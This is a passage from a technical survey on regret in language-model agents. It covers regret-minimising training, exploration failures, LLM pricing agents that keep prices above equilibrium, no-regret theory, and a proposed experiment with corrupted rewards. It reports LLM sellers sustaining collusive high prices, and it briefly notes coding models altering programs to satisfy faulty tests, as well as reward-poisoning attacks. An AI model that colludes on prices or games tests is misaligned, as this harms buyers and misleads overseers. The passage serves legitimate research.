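Developers can calculate regret from the losses after a run, so they can train a model to reduce it without knowing the correct action in each round. Park and colleagues generate random loss sequences, let the model play, and adjust its weights to lower its regret, with more emphasis on the sequences where regret is highest. They prove that for a very simple attention model, a small version of the networks behind language models, the best weights implement follow-the-regularized-leader. Small networks trained this way matched that algorithm on the two sequences on which GPT-4 had failed, but GPT-4 had lower regret than they did in repeated games.

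That proof does not cover agents that choose probabilities over a finite set of actions, a case Park and Ozdaglar (2026) study in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*. One solution to their training problem is exponential weights with a learning rate of order 1/√T, up to logarithms. They also define a training loss based on swap regret, and a solution for that loss reproduces Blum and Mansour's construction.

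These solutions are stationary points, so training would make no further changes once it reached them, but the theorems do not show that training will reach them. The theorems also assume full information and independent, normally distributed losses during training.

In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tune an existing language model on its own low-regret runs, including the reasoning it wrote. They report better decisions in several models, including GPT-4o mini, and on tasks with different lengths and reward processes.

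### Learning only from the rewards received

With bandit feedback, an agent must also try actions that look worse. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, worked out the right approach in its written reasoning in 87% of cases, but in 58% of those it still chose the action that looked best so far. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning lowered the regret of the 2B and 9B versions in problems with up to 20 actions. These problems lasted only about 50 rounds, too few to show how regret grows.

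A more direct sign of failure is that an agent stops choosing the best action. *DORA Explorer* (2026) reports the share of runs in which an agent never chooses the best action in the second half. If that action's average reward is Δ higher than the next best, the second half of such a run adds about ΔT/2 or more to the regret. If the share of these runs does not shrink as T grows, the agent's regret per round cannot vanish.

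Action names may also matter. Exp3's regret bound does not depend on them, but *Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that they bias how language models explore. A model could therefore have low regret in one game and high regret in another with identical payoffs but different action names.

Language-model agents can also struggle when payoffs change. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) compares language-model sellers with bandit algorithms in auctions where buyers' preferences suddenly shift. Some of the sellers bid at cost, gave up, or adjusted too little after the shift.

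None of these experiments establishes vanishing regret for a current language model under bandit feedback.

### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two language models set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. A seller could attract more customers by lowering its price, but not all of them. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept written notes from round to round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation with the other seller.

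In 42 runs with GPT-4, prices settled above the one-round Nash equilibrium. One version of the instructions brought profits close to a monopolist's. A version that mentioned gaining sales by undercutting led to lower prices, though still above equilibrium. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The table compares the averages over the last 50 rounds with the two benchmarks.

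| | Nash equilibrium | GPT-5.2 | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| Profit per seller | 22.3 | 27.2 | 33.8 |

Fish and colleagues do not report regret, but their demand formula lets us calculate the CCE gap for constant prices. If both sellers always charged 1.79, each would earn about 32.5 per round. A seller that charged 1.61 instead would earn about 35.9 while its rival stayed at 1.79, so the gap would be about 3.5. If both always charged the monopoly price, the gap would be about 7. Actual prices varied within and between runs, so these figures are only illustrations.

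The agents seem to have kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. An agent that avoids a price war can have high external regret and low policy regret, like a tit-for-tat player.

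However, the retaliation that Fish and colleagues measured looks too weak to justify the high prices. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, when one seller cut its price by 1, the other cut its own by about 0.10 in the next round. Allowing for the persistence of prices, the total response to a permanent cut of 1 is about 0.20. If a seller lowered its price from the monopoly level of 1.92 to 1.66, its rival would eventually lower its own by about 0.05, which would take back only about 2 of the 7 gained in profit. On these numbers, the agents have substantial policy regret too. But the estimate is an average over mostly ordinary price changes, and a large, permanent cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

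Researchers could settle this point by experiment, because they can return a simulated market to any earlier round. They could restart a run with one seller fixed at a lower price, let the other respond, and compare profits. Repeating this for each price would directly measure policy regret against fixed prices, which is rarely possible with human players.

Language models have also departed from one-round equilibrium in other markets. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) found that sellers in repeated energy auctions pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium and that play did not converge within the experiment. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market between them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) fitted agents' behaviour with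 rules based on how many rounds were left and whether opponents had stopped cooperating. A standard no-regret algorithm does not use either factor as a reason to cooperate.

### High prices without regret

High average prices do not by themselves prove that an agent has external regret. Suppose two sellers have no costs, customers pay at most 1, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market, with ties split equally. In each round, both sellers post the same price, which varies from round to round. For every d between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1, the price is at least d in a fraction 1/(ed) of the rounds.

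The average price is then 0.74, and each seller earns 0.37 per round. A seller that had always charged d would have sold in at most a fraction 0.37/d of rounds and earned at most 0.37 per round, so neither seller has external regret and this play is a CCE. But a seller that had slightly undercut each price would have earned almost 0.74 per round, so swap regret is about 0.37 per round.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) similarly proves that some pairs of no-regret learners can reach arbitrarily high prices under the type of demand in Fish and colleagues' experiment. The proof covers a market where customers must buy from one of the two sellers, whereas Fish and colleagues' customers could also buy nothing.

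Nisan and Zerah also identify a broad class of agents that cannot keep prices high in either market. These agents learn to avoid any action that has almost always done worse than a particular alternative. The class includes mean-based learners such as Exp3 and all learners with vanishing swap regret. When two of them compete, their prices end up close to the Nash equilibrium in almost all rounds.

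If language models kept prices high indefinitely in such a market, at least one of them must therefore be outside this class. The agents could not then both have vanishing swap regret, but both could still have vanishing external regret. A run of 300 rounds cannot show whether prices would stay high indefinitely, and Exp3 may need far more rounds than that to reach competitive prices.

### The effect of what the agent sees

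*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same kind of model can compete or keep prices high, depending on how it receives information. In the market it studies, the cheaper seller serves everyone. Agents kept prices high against each other when they saw a full history that included their rival's prices and set a price every round. They moved close to the lowest prices when they instead saw summaries of their own results and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 rounds.

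In further tests in a market with less severe competition, it made little difference whether agents chose a single price or a distribution. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects. When agents saw full histories and rival prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the opponent's behaviour, compared with 3–6% when they saw summaries and no rival prices. An agent that sees only its own reward may therefore behave more like an ordinary bandit learner, although this does not show that its regret vanishes.

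Bichler and colleagues also matched the agents that saw summaries against Exp3 and three other learning algorithms. Over 2,000 rounds, the language models earned 71–72% of the total profit, mostly by undercutting. However, 2,000 rounds is a short time for Exp3. With 21 possible prices and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret bound at that point is still about 0.25 per round. Bandit learners in these markets took 100,000 to 10 million rounds to settle at competitive prices.

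The advantage disappeared against faster learners. A language model that saw the full history earned only 29% of the profit over 300 rounds against an algorithm that used full information.

Doing well against these opponents does not guarantee low regret against every opponent. Bichler and colleagues built a simple algorithm that imitates the agents that saw summaries. It keeps most of its previous price distribution, favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones. It reproduced the agents' final prices with an average error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its regret grows in proportion to T against some fixed sequences of opponents' prices. The language models may share this weakness, since they behaved similarly in the markets tested.

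### Noisy, delayed and manipulated rewards

No one appears to have published an experiment that manipulates or delays the reward reports of language-model agents in a repeated game and measures the CCE gap in both observed and true rewards. The closest evidence covers only parts of the problem.

Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and still found high prices. But these shocks changed the sellers' actual profits, so the reported profits were still correct. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect test cases and found that even recent models often changed their programs to satisfy them. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies models that learn from the history in their input when the rewards are manipulated.

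A small experiment could fill the gap by having two language models play the earlier game in which cooperation truly earns 0.1 more than defection, with reward errors of 0.15 that make the game look like the original prisoner's dilemma. The two CCE gaps would then distinguish agents that follow their observed rewards from agents that cooperate to benefit in future rounds.

| Play | Observed CCE gap | True CCE gap |
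|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both always cooperate | 0.2 | 0 |

No-regret learners would end up in the first row, and agents that sustain cooperation, as tit-for-tat does, would end up in the second. The cooperating agents would have high observed regret, which happens to protect them from the false rewards.

If the corruption is permanent, researchers do not even need new runs. The agents receive exactly the same information as in an honest prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, so existing records of such games can be scored with both payoff tables. New experiments are needed when the corruption changes over time or depends on the agents' actions. With 2,000 rounds per run, useful schedules would be:

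- correct rewards throughout, as a baseline;
- the false table for the first 200 rounds only, which gives an all-action count of 30 per agent;
- the false table for 200 rounds in the middle of the run;
- a strong adversary that reports 0 whenever an agent cooperates, until it has used up a budget of 50, 100 or 200 per agent;
- correct rewards that arrive ten rounds late.

In the main condition, each agent should see only its own actions and rewards. A second condition would also show it the other agent's actions. Giving the actions neutral names and swapping them between runs would limit the effect of associations from training. Pairs of agents running Exp3-IX and CRW-FTRL would provide a comparison. In another condition, the prompt could warn that some rewards may be false. A language model might use this warning to decide which rewards to trust, whereas a standard algorithm can use it only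 through settings such as an assumed corruption budget.

The researchers know both payoff tables, so they can calculate both CCE gaps exactly from the recorded actions, for the whole run and for each block of 200 rounds. For delayed rewards, they should use the rewards that eventually arrive. Under the strong adversary, they should also record the reward the adversary would have reported for the action not taken, since the observed gap depends on those rewards too.

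The planned 2,000 rounds are enough to separate the two rows of the table under permanent corruption. Exp3's regret bound over that length is about 74, so on average each agent would cooperate in at most 19% of rounds. Its observed regret would be at most 0.037 per round and its true regret at least 0.081 per round. Twenty runs per condition would show how much the outcome varies, but testing whether either gap continues to shrink would require longer runs.
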